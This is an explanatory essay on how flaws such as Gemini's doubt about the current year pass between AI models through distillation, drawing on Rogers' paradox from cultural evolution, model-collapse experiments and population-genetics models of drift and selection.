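# Whether inferior behaviours become fixed when AI models are trained on other models' outputs

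## How models learn from other models, and what it means for a behaviour to become fixed

Developers of AI language models often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. This is called distillation when the aim is for the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs. Skills pass from teacher to student this way, and flaws can too. For example, when a user asks one of Google's Gemini models to summarise a document dated 2026, the model sometimes doubts that the year is 2026. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traces this habit to the teacher. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash, at a stage before it had learned to act as an assistant, on 10,000 prompts with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. This student also doubted the date. A second student, with the same starting point and prompts but with answers from two other companies' models,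 did not.

Doubting the date doesn't help users, and an alternative was clearly available. When does an inferior behaviour like this spread from model to model, and when does it persist? When is imitation worthwhile despite its drawbacks? And what changes if a model gains knowledge from another model without copying its behaviour?

Training one model to imitate another is popular because it is cheap. Techzine dates the idea to 2006, when Rich Caruana's team found that a small classifier could learn from a larger one's labels and keep much of its knowledge. Geoffrey Hinton and others introduced the terms "teacher" and "student" in 2015. DistilBERT, released in 2019, was 40 per cent smaller than its teacher and 60 per cent faster, and kept 97 per cent of its performance. This method, called distillation, is now part of the broader practice of training on synthetic data, which is any training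 data that a model generated, whether or not the goal is to copy that model.

### What the student sees of its teacher

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the text so far. Software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and then the step repeats. A complete response sampled this way is called a rollout. For a model that uses tools, a rollout is a complete sequence of actions.

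A teacher continuing "The capital of Australia is" might give Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and everything else 0.02. A student that trains on the teacher's text gets one rollout, most likely one containing Canberra. Supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, then makes the tokens in that rollout more probable for the student. The penalty for each token is −log q, where q is the probability that the student gave it. The student can't learn from that single rollout that the teacher gave Sydney 0.08. A student that trains on the teacher's probabilities gets all of them at every position, and training reduces the gap between its probabilities and the teacher's. Forward KL weights that gap by the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL weights it by the student's.

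The two methods are closer than they look. Over very many rollouts the average penalty for this one token comes to

−[0.90 log q(Canberra) + 0.08 log q(Sydney) + …]

and this is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. So text, in enough quantity, aims the student at the same target, error rate included. It is just a noisier report of it.

Students differ from their teachers mostly because of how developers prepare the training data. Developers may have the teacher always write its most probable answer, which removes the Sydney error from the data. But if the teacher gives a wrong answer a 55% probability and the right one 45%, the same method puts the wrong answer in the data every time, and the student ends up worse than its teacher.

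It also matters who writes the training text. In their textbook chapter on the subject in *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) distinguish off-policy from on-policy distillation. In off-policy distillation, the student learns from existing text, usually the teacher's. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, so training covers the situations that the student's own output leads to, including those that follow from its mistakes.

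Not every student has these options. A company that owns the teacher can read its probabilities, but an outside customer mostly gets text. According to Techzine, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer show all the reasoning that their models write before an answer.

### Behaviour, evidence and parameters

In all of these procedures, the teacher's outputs are the student's target, so a student that trained perfectly would reproduce the teacher's behaviour exactly, including its mistakes.

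A model can instead learn from evidence about which behaviour works, such as a record of what another model tried and how it turned out, a reward, or a critique of its own attempt. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric. The grades could then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model makes attempts and the well-rewarded ones become more likely. A model trained this way learns to give the answers Claude grades most highly, rather than to write as Claude writes. Those answers could be better than Claude's own, or they could be poor answers that Claude overrates. The model can therefore inherit Claude's mistakes in judging answers without inheriting its mistakes in producing them.

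On-policy distillation copies behaviour, even though the teacher scores the student's work as a grader would. The score depends on the probability the teacher assigns to each token, so the best a student can do is match the teacher. A useful check is whether a perfect learner would end up matching the teacher or scoring best on some outside measure.

A model can also inherit behaviours through parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model outputs. Someone who has the file containing them can copy it, or average them with the parameters of a related model. A copy has every behaviour of the original, including those nobody has tested for, while the behaviour of an averaged model is harder to predict. Customers of a closed model can do neither, because they don't have access to the file.

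### What counts as inferior, and what counts as fixed

An inferior behaviour is one that does worse on a stated measure than an alternative the learner could have acquired. Gemini's doubt about the date qualifies because the second student shows that an alternative was available. If a small student and its teacher both fail to prove a hard theorem, the student's failure does not qualify unless some available training would have enabled it to succeed.

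Whether a behaviour counts as inferior can depend on what is measured. Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from such topics. A model that does this informs its users less well but, if Anthropic is right, behaves more as its developer wanted.

The word "fixed" comes from population genetics, where a gene variant is fixed once every member of a population carries it. A model's behaviour is fixed when all later models in a line or population show it and nothing in their training removes it. A fixed behaviour need not be permanent, because a new source of data or a new test can dislodge it, just as a new mutation can displace a fixed variant.

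The Gemini experiment showed a flaw passing once, from one teacher to one student, which is not enough to show that it would become fixed. Whether a flaw persists along a chain of models, each trained on the outputs of the one before, depends on how much of it passes on at each step. Suppose that the first teacher shows a flaw in a share s of its answers, and that each student keeps a fraction r of its own teacher's rate. After n generations the rate is s·rⁿ. With r = 0.8 the flaw drops to about 11 per cent of its original rate by the tenth generation, and with r = 1 it never fades. The student that learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro doubted the date less often than its teacher, which hints at an r below 1, but a single step cannot show whether r would hold steady over the next nine.

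A flaw becomes fixed in a population of models only if it both spreads widely and persists. One lineage may keep a flaw indefinitely while every other model is free of it. A flaw can also spread from a popular teacher to a dozen unrelated students in a single generation, then disappear from all of them when their developers next retrain.

Nor does the same flaw in many models prove that any of them copied it. Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict an enormous body of text, and developers draw much of that text from the same public web. Doubt about the date could easily arise there, since text that stops in 2025 treats 2026 as the future. Google DeepMind included this possibility among its hypotheses: a trait that pretraining has locked in should show up whatever answers the student trains on afterwards. Hence the design of the experiment, which held the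 starting model and the prompts constant and changed only who wrote the answers. The habit went away with the Gemini answers, so pretraining alone cannot account for it. Comparing finished models from different companies would not have settled this, because such models differ in everything at once. (The public web also contains a growing amount of text that models wrote, so "common data" can itself be copying by a detour.)

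Selection signals work against bad habits. A selection signal is any test, reward or filter that makes better behaviours more likely to be passed on. If a teacher model solves 60 per cent of a set of problems and the developer keeps only the correct solutions, the student never sees the teacher's failed attempts and may well outperform its teacher. But a filter acts only on what it checks, so an accurate summary that opens with a paragraph of doubt about the current date would still pass a test of accuracy.

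### How common the practice is in 2026

Anthropic writes that frontier laboratories regularly distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Toner (2026) said the same of the major AI companies in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, and gave Google's fast, low-cost Gemini Flash series as an example, citing Google's chief AI scientist, Jeff Dean. She added that academics also distil commercial models for research. Distillation also happens openly between companies. The second Gemini student above learned from the published training data of Olmo 3, an American open model, and according to Google DeepMind the answers in that data came from two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

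Distillation is disputed when it is done without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of extracting Claude's capabilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

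Anthropic made a larger accusation in June. In a letter to two US senators, it said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, which reported on the letter in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) summarises a later report in which Anthropic names at least seven laboratories and puts Alibaba's total at over 151 million exchanges from May to July. The two periods overlap, so the figures should not be added together.

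The US government has taken the same side. In September, three of its agencies, including the National Security Agency, named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how they build models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations and that none of the six companies answered requests for comment. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. He called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back.

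These remain allegations, and Anthropic, which makes most of them, competes with the companies it accuses. In its February post, Anthropic describes its grounds (IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners) but does not publish the underlying records. The totals count exchanges with Claude, so they do not show how much of that text was used in training or which of Claude's habits, good or bad, the trained models picked up. Anthropic predicts that models built this way are unlikely to keep its safeguards, but gives no measurement.

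If the allegations are even roughly right, though, several of the best-known Chinese model families were all trained on Claude's outputs, and a flaw in Claude could easily spread to all of them. Models may also learn flaws that a provider introduced on purpose. According to The Next Web, the September advisory suggests that providers subtly alter the outputs they send to suspected distillers, without telling them.

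Four questions apply to every case in which one model learns from another: what the learner copied, whether the behaviour was worse than an available alternative, whether it lasted, and whether any selection signal acted against it. In the Gemini experiment, the learner copied the text of the teacher's answers. The behaviour was worse than an available alternative, as the second student shows. It lasted for one generation, but nobody ran a second. No selection signal acted against it in that first training run.

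## Rogers' model of copying: when imitation pays

The Gemini student copied one teacher, once. Copying gets more complicated in a population where learners can also copy other copiers, and the standard way to think about that comes from anthropology. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) imagined a species called the snerdwump, in which some individuals work out for themselves how to behave and others copy. He showed that natural selection can produce the ability to learn from others without making the species better off, contrary to what many researchers had assumed.

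### The model step by step

In each generation one behaviour suits the current environment, and it is worth b to anyone who has it. An individual learner always finds it, but pays a cost c in time, energy or risk, and so ends up with b − c. A copier pays nothing and takes over the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. Between generations the environment changes with probability u, and a change makes all older behaviour worthless. (In Rogers' own version outdated behaviour helps as often as it harms, so it is worth nothing on average. He also writes the cost as a fraction of b.)

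Let p be the share of the population that copies, and q the chance that a copier is right. For a copier to be right, the environment must have stayed the same, which has probability 1 − u, and the individual it copied must have been right. With probability 1 − p that individual was a learner, who is always right. With probability p it was another copier, who was right with probability q. So once the population has settled down,

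q = (1−u)[(1−p) + pq]

and solving for q gives

q = (1−u)(1−p) / (1 − (1−u)p).

Rogers derives the same formula from how long ago somebody last learned the copied behaviour first-hand. The chance that this happened τ generations ago is p^(τ−1)(1−p), and the chance that nothing has changed since then is (1−u)^τ. Multiplying the two and summing over all τ gives q.

When almost nobody copies, q is close to 1 − u, because nearly everyone has just learned first-hand. A rare copier then earns (1−u)b and a learner earns b − c, so copying spreads only if u is below c/b. As copying spreads, q falls, and it would be zero if everybody copied, because nobody would be tracking the environment.

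At some intermediate proportion of copiers, copiers and learners earn the same, and copying stops spreading. At that point bq = b − c, so q = 1 − c/b. Learners earn b − c however many others copy, so the population averages b − c, the same as before anyone copied. This result became known as Rogers' paradox.

Suppose that u = 0.1 and c = 0.4b. Learners always earn 0.60b, and the other payoffs depend on how many copy:

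| Share that copies | Copier's payoff | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|
| almost 0 | 0.90b | 0.60b |
| 0.50 | 0.82b | 0.71b |
| 0.83 | 0.60b | 0.60b |
| 0.95 | 0.31b | 0.32b |

The population does best, at about 0.71b, when slightly more than half of it copies. Copiers still do better than learners at that point, so copying keeps spreading until p reaches about 0.83 and the gain has disappeared.

At that equilibrium 40 per cent of the copiers, or a third of the whole population, are doing something outdated. But no particular outdated behaviour becomes fixed. After the environment changes, the only snerdwumps that still show the old behaviour are copiers that copied someone who had it. Its share of the population is therefore p after one generation and pⁿ after n generations. With p = 0.83, that is about 16 per cent after ten generations. A flaw in a lineage of models declines in the same way,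 with the retention rate r in place of p. The old behaviour would last forever only if p were 1, and copying loses its advantage over learning well before p gets that high.

### Copying, then checking

A copier in Rogers' model keeps whatever behaviour it copied, even a useless one. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) added an animal that copies first, checks whether the behaviour works, and learns alone if it doesn't.

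If checking is free and perfect, this critical learner earns b − (1−q)c. That is more than an individual learner earns, because an individual learner incurs c every time. It is also (1−q)(b−c) more than a pure copier earns, because the critical learner recovers from a bad copy. Critical learners therefore take over. Everyone then ends each generation with the right behaviour, and a copy fails only when the environment has just changed, so the mean payoff is b − uc, or 0.96b in the example. Enquist and colleagues found that no rival strategy can displace critical learning unless copying is very inaccurate or much costlier than learning alone, or the environment is highly variable.

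Checking usually takes effort, however. If each check reduces a learner's payoff by k, a population of critical learners earns 0.96b − k. A pure copier among them skips the check and is still right 90 per cent of the time, because everyone it might copy has checked, so it earns 0.90b. If k is above 0.06b, pure copiers spread until (1−q)(b−c) = k. With k = 0.12b the population ends up at 0.80b. With k = 0.24b it falls back to 0.60b, even though it would earn 0.72b if everyone kept checking. The free-riding that Rogers described therefore returns, with pure copiers now relying on the checks that others make.

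An unreliable check may reject a good behaviour, so that the learner wastes effort finding it again, or pass a bad one, which others may then copy. Suppose that everyone checks, that checking takes no effort, and that each check misses half of all bad behaviours at random. The population's payoff is still about 0.87b, because a bad behaviour that passes one check is checked again in the next generation. If checks miss nine out of ten bad behaviours, the payoff falls to 0.51b, which is lower than if nobody copied.

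Those figures hold only if the misses are random. If everyone uses the same test and a particular flaw always passes it, repeating the test won't make that flaw less common. Developers who filter synthetic data run this risk. Noisy or delayed payoffs also slow improvement, according to *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, whereas learners who see accurate payoffs at once can weed out worse solutions.

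Rogers also assumes that copying is always accurate. Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010) dropped that assumption in *One cultural parent makes no culture*. If each individual copies a skill from one other individual, and copying works 90 per cent of the time, the population loses a tenth of its skilled members in every generation until none remain. If those who fail to copy the skill then try to learn it alone, about 47 per cent of them must succeed to keep the skill at 90 per cent of the population.

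Traits persist much more easily when learners copy several individuals. A trait persists if the chance that one attempt at copying succeeds, multiplied by the number of individuals each learner tries to copy, is more than 1. With two individuals, any success rate above one half is enough. The trait doesn't have to be useful, so a pointless habit that learners pick up from several others can outlast a valuable skill they pick up from only one.

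### Tournaments between learning strategies

All of these calculations compare a few strategies that the theorist chose, whereas in a tournament anyone can enter a strategy. Rendell and colleagues published the results of one such tournament in 2010. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) reports on another, which extended the simulated world of the first, offered €25,000 in prize money and drew 51 entries.

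Each simulation had 100 agents and 100 possible behaviours. Most behaviours had low payoffs, a few had high ones, and the payoffs changed over time. In each round an agent could use a behaviour it knew and collect the payoff, or forgo a payoff to learn. Learning meant trying a new behaviour at random, copying another agent, or refining a behaviour it already knew. Agents with higher payoffs had more offspring, which inherited their strategy. An entry's score was its share of the population in the last quarter of the simulation.

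The first stage pitted every entry against every other, in 2,550 contests. Entries scored higher if they spent less time learning and more time collecting payoffs. They also scored higher if more of their learning was copying (regression coefficient 0.379, standard error 0.077), as in the earlier tournament.

The "refinement paradox" is that refined behaviours had higher payoffs, but refining did not generally benefit the agents that did it, because others could copy a refined behaviour and get the improvements without spending rounds on them. This is Rogers' problem with improvement in place of discovery. The measured penalty for refining in the first stage was small and uncertain, though, at −0.057 with a standard error of 0.035. Entries that refined only under certain conditions did best while behaviours were still improving, and simple copiers did well once behaviours were highly refined.

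Copying does better here than in Rogers' model partly because agents could copy only what another agent was using at that moment, and agents have good reason to use the best behaviour they know. Another reason is that copiers also got an estimate of the payoff. Still, a high score means only that an entry outcompeted its rivals. Copiers in Rogers' model also outcompete their rivals as they spread, but they leave nobody better off.

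The agents also converged on a small number of successful behaviours. People do something similar when they can see each other's scores. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* reports that entrants mostly copied the most successful program and their entries became more alike over time. This convergence is harmless if the leading program is the best available, but if it has a flaw that the scores don't capture, most entries will soon have the flaw too.

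### Experiments with people

A simulated critical learner drops a bad behaviour as soon as it fails. People may find this harder, because what they have learned from others affects which alternatives they try. For example, the designers of early aircraft gas turbines attached the blades in a position that overheated the disc holding them, so they had to use a dense, expensive and less reliable steel. They took almost a decade to find the remedy, which was to move the attachment point further away.

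Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), who tell this story in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration*, tested the idea on 200 people in Lille. Each participant had to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which gives 20,736 possible wheels. The best wheels have most of their weight close to the axle, so they spin easily, and the top weight a little further out, so they start quickly.

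There were five groups of 40 participants. One group got no advice, and everyone else read a one-sentence theory from someone who had done the task before. One group got the correct theory, two got theories that were half right, and one got a misleading theory about horizontal and vertical weights. Everyone then had five trials, in which they got accurate feedback on speed and earned money for fast wheels. Afterwards, they chose a final wheel and wrote down their own theory.

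None of the participants without advice ended up with either the misleading theory or the correct one. Of those who had read the misleading theory, 30 per cent ended up with it, and of those who had read the correct theory, 45 per cent did. The groups with advice kept experimenting, trying about as many different wheels in five trials as participants without advice, who averaged 4.75. But those with the misleading theory mostly tried wheels that fitted it, so they rarely saw anything that could have proved it wrong.

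The harm was modest. Derex and colleagues found no reliable difference in pay on the final wheel between the misled group and the group without advice. The misled group seemed to improve more slowly, but the uncertainty range for that difference included zero. Only 30 per cent of the people who read the misleading theory ended up with it. If each link in a chain of learners kept it at that rate, under 3 per cent would hold it after three links. The correct theory, at 45 per cent, would fall to about 9 per cent. The experiment shows that a bad idea can survive good feedback for one generation, but not that it would become fixed. The participants also worked alone and could not compare their theory with anyone else's.

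Other experiments suggest that selective copying can compensate for much of what learners don't understand. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews studies in which people improved a technology over several generations without understanding why it worked, as long as later learners copied the successful versions. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* notes that several research groups have found people in laboratories copying less than would benefit them, so it isn't clear that people copy too much.

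### Adding AI to the model

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, simulated a population of 1,000 people who had access to an AI system. The environment changed with probability 0.01 at each step, and people whose behaviour suited it were more likely to survive. Learning individually worked about 63 per cent of the time, after accounting for the penalty it carried. Anyone could instead copy the AI system without a penalty. The AI system also copied people, since it was updated after each step to match the population's average.

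The population's long-run score (roughly, the share of people with the right behaviour) was 0.58 with individual learners only, and it was still 0.58 when the AI system was added. Making the AI system easier to learn from or more reliable, relative to copying another person, did not change the score.

The score rose when people could check the AI system's output and then learn alone if it was wrong, though it rose less in a rapidly changing environment. Collins and colleagues also tried making the choice in advance, by making the system unavailable whenever learning alone had the better expected result. People then relied on it far less, but the long-run score stayed the same. That result may depend on the set-up, since Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) report in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* that they resolved a variant of the paradox by helping agents decide which ways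 of learning to prioritise.

The largest gains came when the AI system could learn from the environment itself, as systems that learn from reward do. If it learned easily and well, the whole population improved substantially, whether or not people checked its output. If it learned easily but was often wrong, the population did worse unless people checked. Updating the AI system too rarely also did harm, especially when the environment changed fast.

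In a final variation, each use of the AI system cut a person's own ability to learn by a tenth, so that ten uses left about 35 per cent of it. The population then did worse than critical learners who had no such loss. When people could also copy each other, at a higher penalty, they gradually moved away from the AI system and the population's score stayed high. Collins and colleagues present these results as an aid to intuition rather than a forecast.

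### How far the model fits models trained on models

In those simulations, people learn from an AI system, but some of Rogers' assumptions still hold when one AI model learns from another. Copying takes far fewer resources than original learning. A student model can copy outdated information, as when a model's outputs express doubt about the current year. Copying is also useful only while others still learn first-hand.

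Developers don't choose teachers at random, however. MiniMax, for example, allegedly turned to the newest Claude model as soon as it came out. McElreath, Wallin and Fasolo (2012), in *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning*, call this payoff-biased learning, which means copying whoever is doing best. Payoff-biased learning should keep q higher than random copying would.

Hardly any language model is purely a copier or purely a learner. A typical one learns from human text, rewards and other models. A company that distils its own large model into a small one benefits from both the learning and the copying, whereas Rogers' learners get nothing from those who copy them. That removes much of the free-rider problem inside a company. Between companies, the problem may be worse than in Rogers' model, where copying never lowers a learner's payoff. A developer that loses customers to a cheap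 imitation has less money for original research.

Rogers' model also leaves out the kind of flaw that matters most here, a behaviour that was wrong from the start. Every behaviour in Rogers' model was right when somebody first learned it and went wrong only because the environment changed. A teacher model can be wrong from the start, and its students then inherit the error. Snerdwumps also copy one behaviour at a time, whereas a student model picks up thousands from the same data, and a filter covers only some of them.

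Finally, Rogers assumes an infinitely large population, so a good behaviour can't disappear by chance. In the worked example, a sixth of the snerdwumps also rediscover the right behaviour in every generation. But a student model learns from a limited number of rollouts, and if a rare but better technique doesn't appear in any of them, the student may never learn it.

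## Repeated training on generated text: how a better technique is lost by chance

Suppose a teacher model uses the better of two techniques on 5 per cent of its attempts at a certain kind of problem. A sample of 100 of these rollouts will contain about five examples of the better technique, but by chance it might contain only two or as many as nine. A student trained on that sample will then use the technique about 2 or 9 per cent of the time. The next student trains on this student's rollouts, so these chance changes accumulate from student to student and can eventually eliminate the technique.

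*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the general process model collapse. In early collapse, models lose rare outputs. In late collapse, their outputs barely resemble the original data and usually vary much less.

### The founding experiment

Shumailov and colleagues first fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and trained the next generation of the model on those continuations. They repeated this for successive generations in five separate runs.

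The measure was perplexity on real test articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles cut it from 115 to 34. Later generations, trained only on generated text, did worse. The paper describes the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or that it rose by 20 to 28 points.

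In another version, each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly. But that version made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original articles may not explain the whole difference.

The samples look worse than the scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the model trained on real articles wrote about Perpendicular Revival churches. The fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Later generations produced more text to which the original model would have assigned a high probability. They also produced some text that the original model would almost never have generated, because each generation learned the errors of the one before.

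Chance was probably not the only cause. The models wrote with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing each token at random. Beam search leaves out rare phrasings in every generation, as happens when a developer always takes the teacher's most probable answer. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from accidents of sampling. Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases to check whether repetitive text was to blame, but perplexity then doubled.

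### Why only one output survives

To isolate chance, Shumailov and colleagues also analysed an idealised learner that makes no errors of its own. It has a finite list of possible outputs, and each generation draws a fixed number of samples from the previous one and exactly reproduces the shares it finds in them. An output with a 1 per cent share has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from 100 samples, compared with 0.6 per cent for an output with a 5 per cent share, so rare outputs tend to disappear first. An absent output never returns, so the list shrinks until one output remains, and every later generation produces only that.

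Biologists call this process the Wright–Fisher model, in which each generation of a population is a random sample of the gene variants in the previous generation. Genetic drift is the change that comes from sampling alone.

The chance that a technique is the one that survives equals its starting share, p. If its share in one generation is x, the next N samples contain it Nx times on average, so its average share in the next generation is still x. Across many lineages that all start at p, the average share therefore stays at p. Since every lineage eventually reaches either 0 or 100 per cent, the technique must take over in a fraction p of them.

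So a better technique with a starting share of 5 per cent becomes fixed in 5 per cent of lineages. In the other 95 per cent, it disappears and the inferior technique becomes fixed. Being better doesn't improve its chances, because the process doesn't select for quality.

A larger sample doesn't change these odds, but it slows the process. One technique or the other takes over after about 40 generations on average when N = 100, and after about 400 when N = 1,000. Within ten generations, about 40 per cent of lineages lose the better technique if N is 100, and hardly any do if N is 1,000.

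### What a small advantage does

A selection signal changes the odds. Suppose that a filter makes a rollout with the better technique 1 + s times as likely to enter the training data as a rollout without it. For small s, the standard approximation in population genetics gives the probability that the technique becomes fixed as

(1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

With a starting share p of 0.05, the results are:

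| Advantage s | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11% | 63% |
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| −0.01 | 1.6% | almost 0 |

An advantage of 1 per cent helps little in a small sample, where chance still decides most cases, but in a sample of 10,000 it makes the better technique nearly certain to take over. Real filters can give a much larger advantage. If the better technique solves 80 per cent of problems and the worse one 60 per cent, and the developer keeps only correct solutions, the advantage s is one third. The better technique then takes over in about 95 per cent of lineages, even with 100 solutions per generation.

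In the bottom row, the filter slightly favours the worse technique, perhaps because a grader prefers its longer explanations. With 100 samples the better technique sometimes survives by luck, but with 1,000 it almost never does. Larger samples reduce the role of luck, so the outcome depends more on the filter, whichever technique it favours.

### How closely real training fits

Several researchers have drawn the comparison with population genetics. Yoon, Hu and colleagues interpreted the loss of diversity in language models as fixation by drift in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024), and said the connection had been largely overlooked. Riis proved in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) that the match with genetic drift is exact for a simple model that learns only word frequencies, if each generation replaces all of the text. If it replaces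 only half, a word missing from the new text keeps half of its old share.

Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, measured how far trained neural networks depart from the Wright–Fisher model. (This is a preprint, and he says AI models ran the experiments and wrote the first draft under his direction.) Networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items that had never appeared in their training data. They lost variety more slowly than drift predicts, but they also preserved spurious items. An image generator instead concentrated on its most common outputs. It started with thirty kinds of handwritten digit, and within fifteen generations it could draw only one.

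Unlike the idealised learner, a student usually starts from a pretrained model, which may already have learned the better technique from human text. The student may therefore still use the technique sometimes even if it is absent from the teacher's rollouts, and a later filter could make it common again. A student may also learn a technique on one kind of problem and apply it to another, so techniques, unlike words, aren't lost one by one.

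The right value of N is also hard to know. A dataset may contain a million rollouts, but if only 100 of them involve the kind of problem where the technique matters, N is 100. Common techniques in large datasets are safe from drift for any realistic number of generations. The risk of loss is greatest for specialised techniques that a teacher rarely needs.

The argument also applies when outputs vary continuously. Shumailov and colleagues show that if each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the previous one, the curve's width shrinks to zero while its centre drifts ever further from the true value. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) treat repeated training as a random walk through a model's possible parameters, in which larger samples produce smaller steps.

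### When the learner has a preference

Drift favours no particular technique, but a learner may find one easier to pick up than another. Cognitive scientists study this through iterated learning, in which each learner in a chain is taught with examples produced by the previous one. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning with Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed learners that begin with a prior, meaning a probability for each hypothesis before they see any examples. Each learner updates these probabilities using its teacher's examples, then picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated values. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as the chain grows, the probability of a learner picking a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first teacher did.

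Suppose the share of teachers who hold each hypothesis already equals its prior probability. Their examples then occur exactly as often as the learners expect, so updating on them does not change the average probabilities. The prior is therefore the only distribution at which the chain can settle.

For example, suppose each learner's prior gives the better technique a 20 per cent chance, and each teacher provides a single example, which reflects its technique 90 per cent of the time. Even if the first teacher always uses the better technique, only 63 per cent of first-generation students adopt it. That share falls to 43 per cent after two generations and 23 per cent after five, then settles at 20 per cent. More examples per generation would slow this decline but not change where it ends.

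The result is different if learners always adopt the likelier hypothesis instead of picking at random. If examples were only 75 per cent reliable, a learner with the same prior would conclude that its teacher used the worse technique whatever examples it saw, and the better technique would disappear in one generation.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied this framework to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. A language model has no explicit prior, but its architecture and pretraining make some behaviours easier to learn than others, and these small preferences can grow over generations. A shortcut that is easy to learn could therefore replace a more reliable method, even if the first teacher used the reliable one in every rollout.

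What is easy to learn can also be good. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* analyses simplified networks and predicts that generations of learners can settle on well-structured data instead of degenerating. The paper notes that the theory has yet to be extended to nonlinear networks, which include all language models.

### Keeping the old data

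The collapse experiment replaced nearly all of the training data in every generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that real-world data accumulates, and found that models trained on the original data plus all later synthetic data avoid collapse.

The drift model helps to explain this. In one example, the pool starts with 100 real examples, five of which show the better technique, and each generation adds 100 rollouts. The first addition makes up half of the new pool, the second a third and the tenth an eleventh, so chance variation has less effect on the technique's share with each generation. However many generations follow, the share stays around 5 per cent, with a standard deviation of less than 1.8 percentage points. If each generation replaced the data instead, the share would eventually reach either 0 or 100 per cent.

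Training on an ever larger pool gets expensive, but a developer can train on a random selection from it. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) simulated this by sampling from the real data and the outputs of all earlier models. The models got somewhat worse, then quickly levelled off. Training on outputs from only the last few models delayed total collapse but did not prevent it.

According to Gilestro, the diversity a lineage keeps depends on how many new real examples each generation adds, not on their percentage of the dataset. He measures diversity as the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ. If each generation adds m new real examples to a much larger set of generated ones, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its original level. One real example per generation preserves about two thirds of the diversity, and ten preserve about 95 per cent.

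Preserving overall diversity is much easier than preserving one particular technique. If a technique appears in one real example out of 10,000, adding 10,000 real examples per generation gives only a 63 per cent chance of including it each time. Choosing examples from the right field helps. In Gilestro's simulation, real data about one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while the same amount spread over ten topics preserved 7 per cent.

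Neither method fixes an inferior behaviour that is already common, though, because both tend to keep the better technique at roughly its original share. New human data also doesn't help with a technique that a model discovered by itself, unless someone saved that model's rollouts.

### Checking data before training on it

The other main remedy is to check synthetic data and train only on what passes. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *Beyond Model Collapse: Scaling Up with Synthesized Data Requires Verification*. Checking can make a rare technique more common, which storing old data cannot do. It plays the same role in a lineage of models as it does for the critical learners in the extension of Rogers' model.

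Riis studied simple models that predict each word from the few words before it and then publish text for later models to learn from. If the models publish whatever they generate, only patterns short enough to fit in their memory last. Longer patterns can persist if the models publish only text that meets a standard of quality or correctness that requires those patterns.

Riis used Arthur Conan Doyle's stories to illustrate a narrower kind of filter, which suppressed words likely to lead the model into contexts it had no data for. The model could then write for longer before it had to fall back on a shorter memory, but its text became more repetitive.

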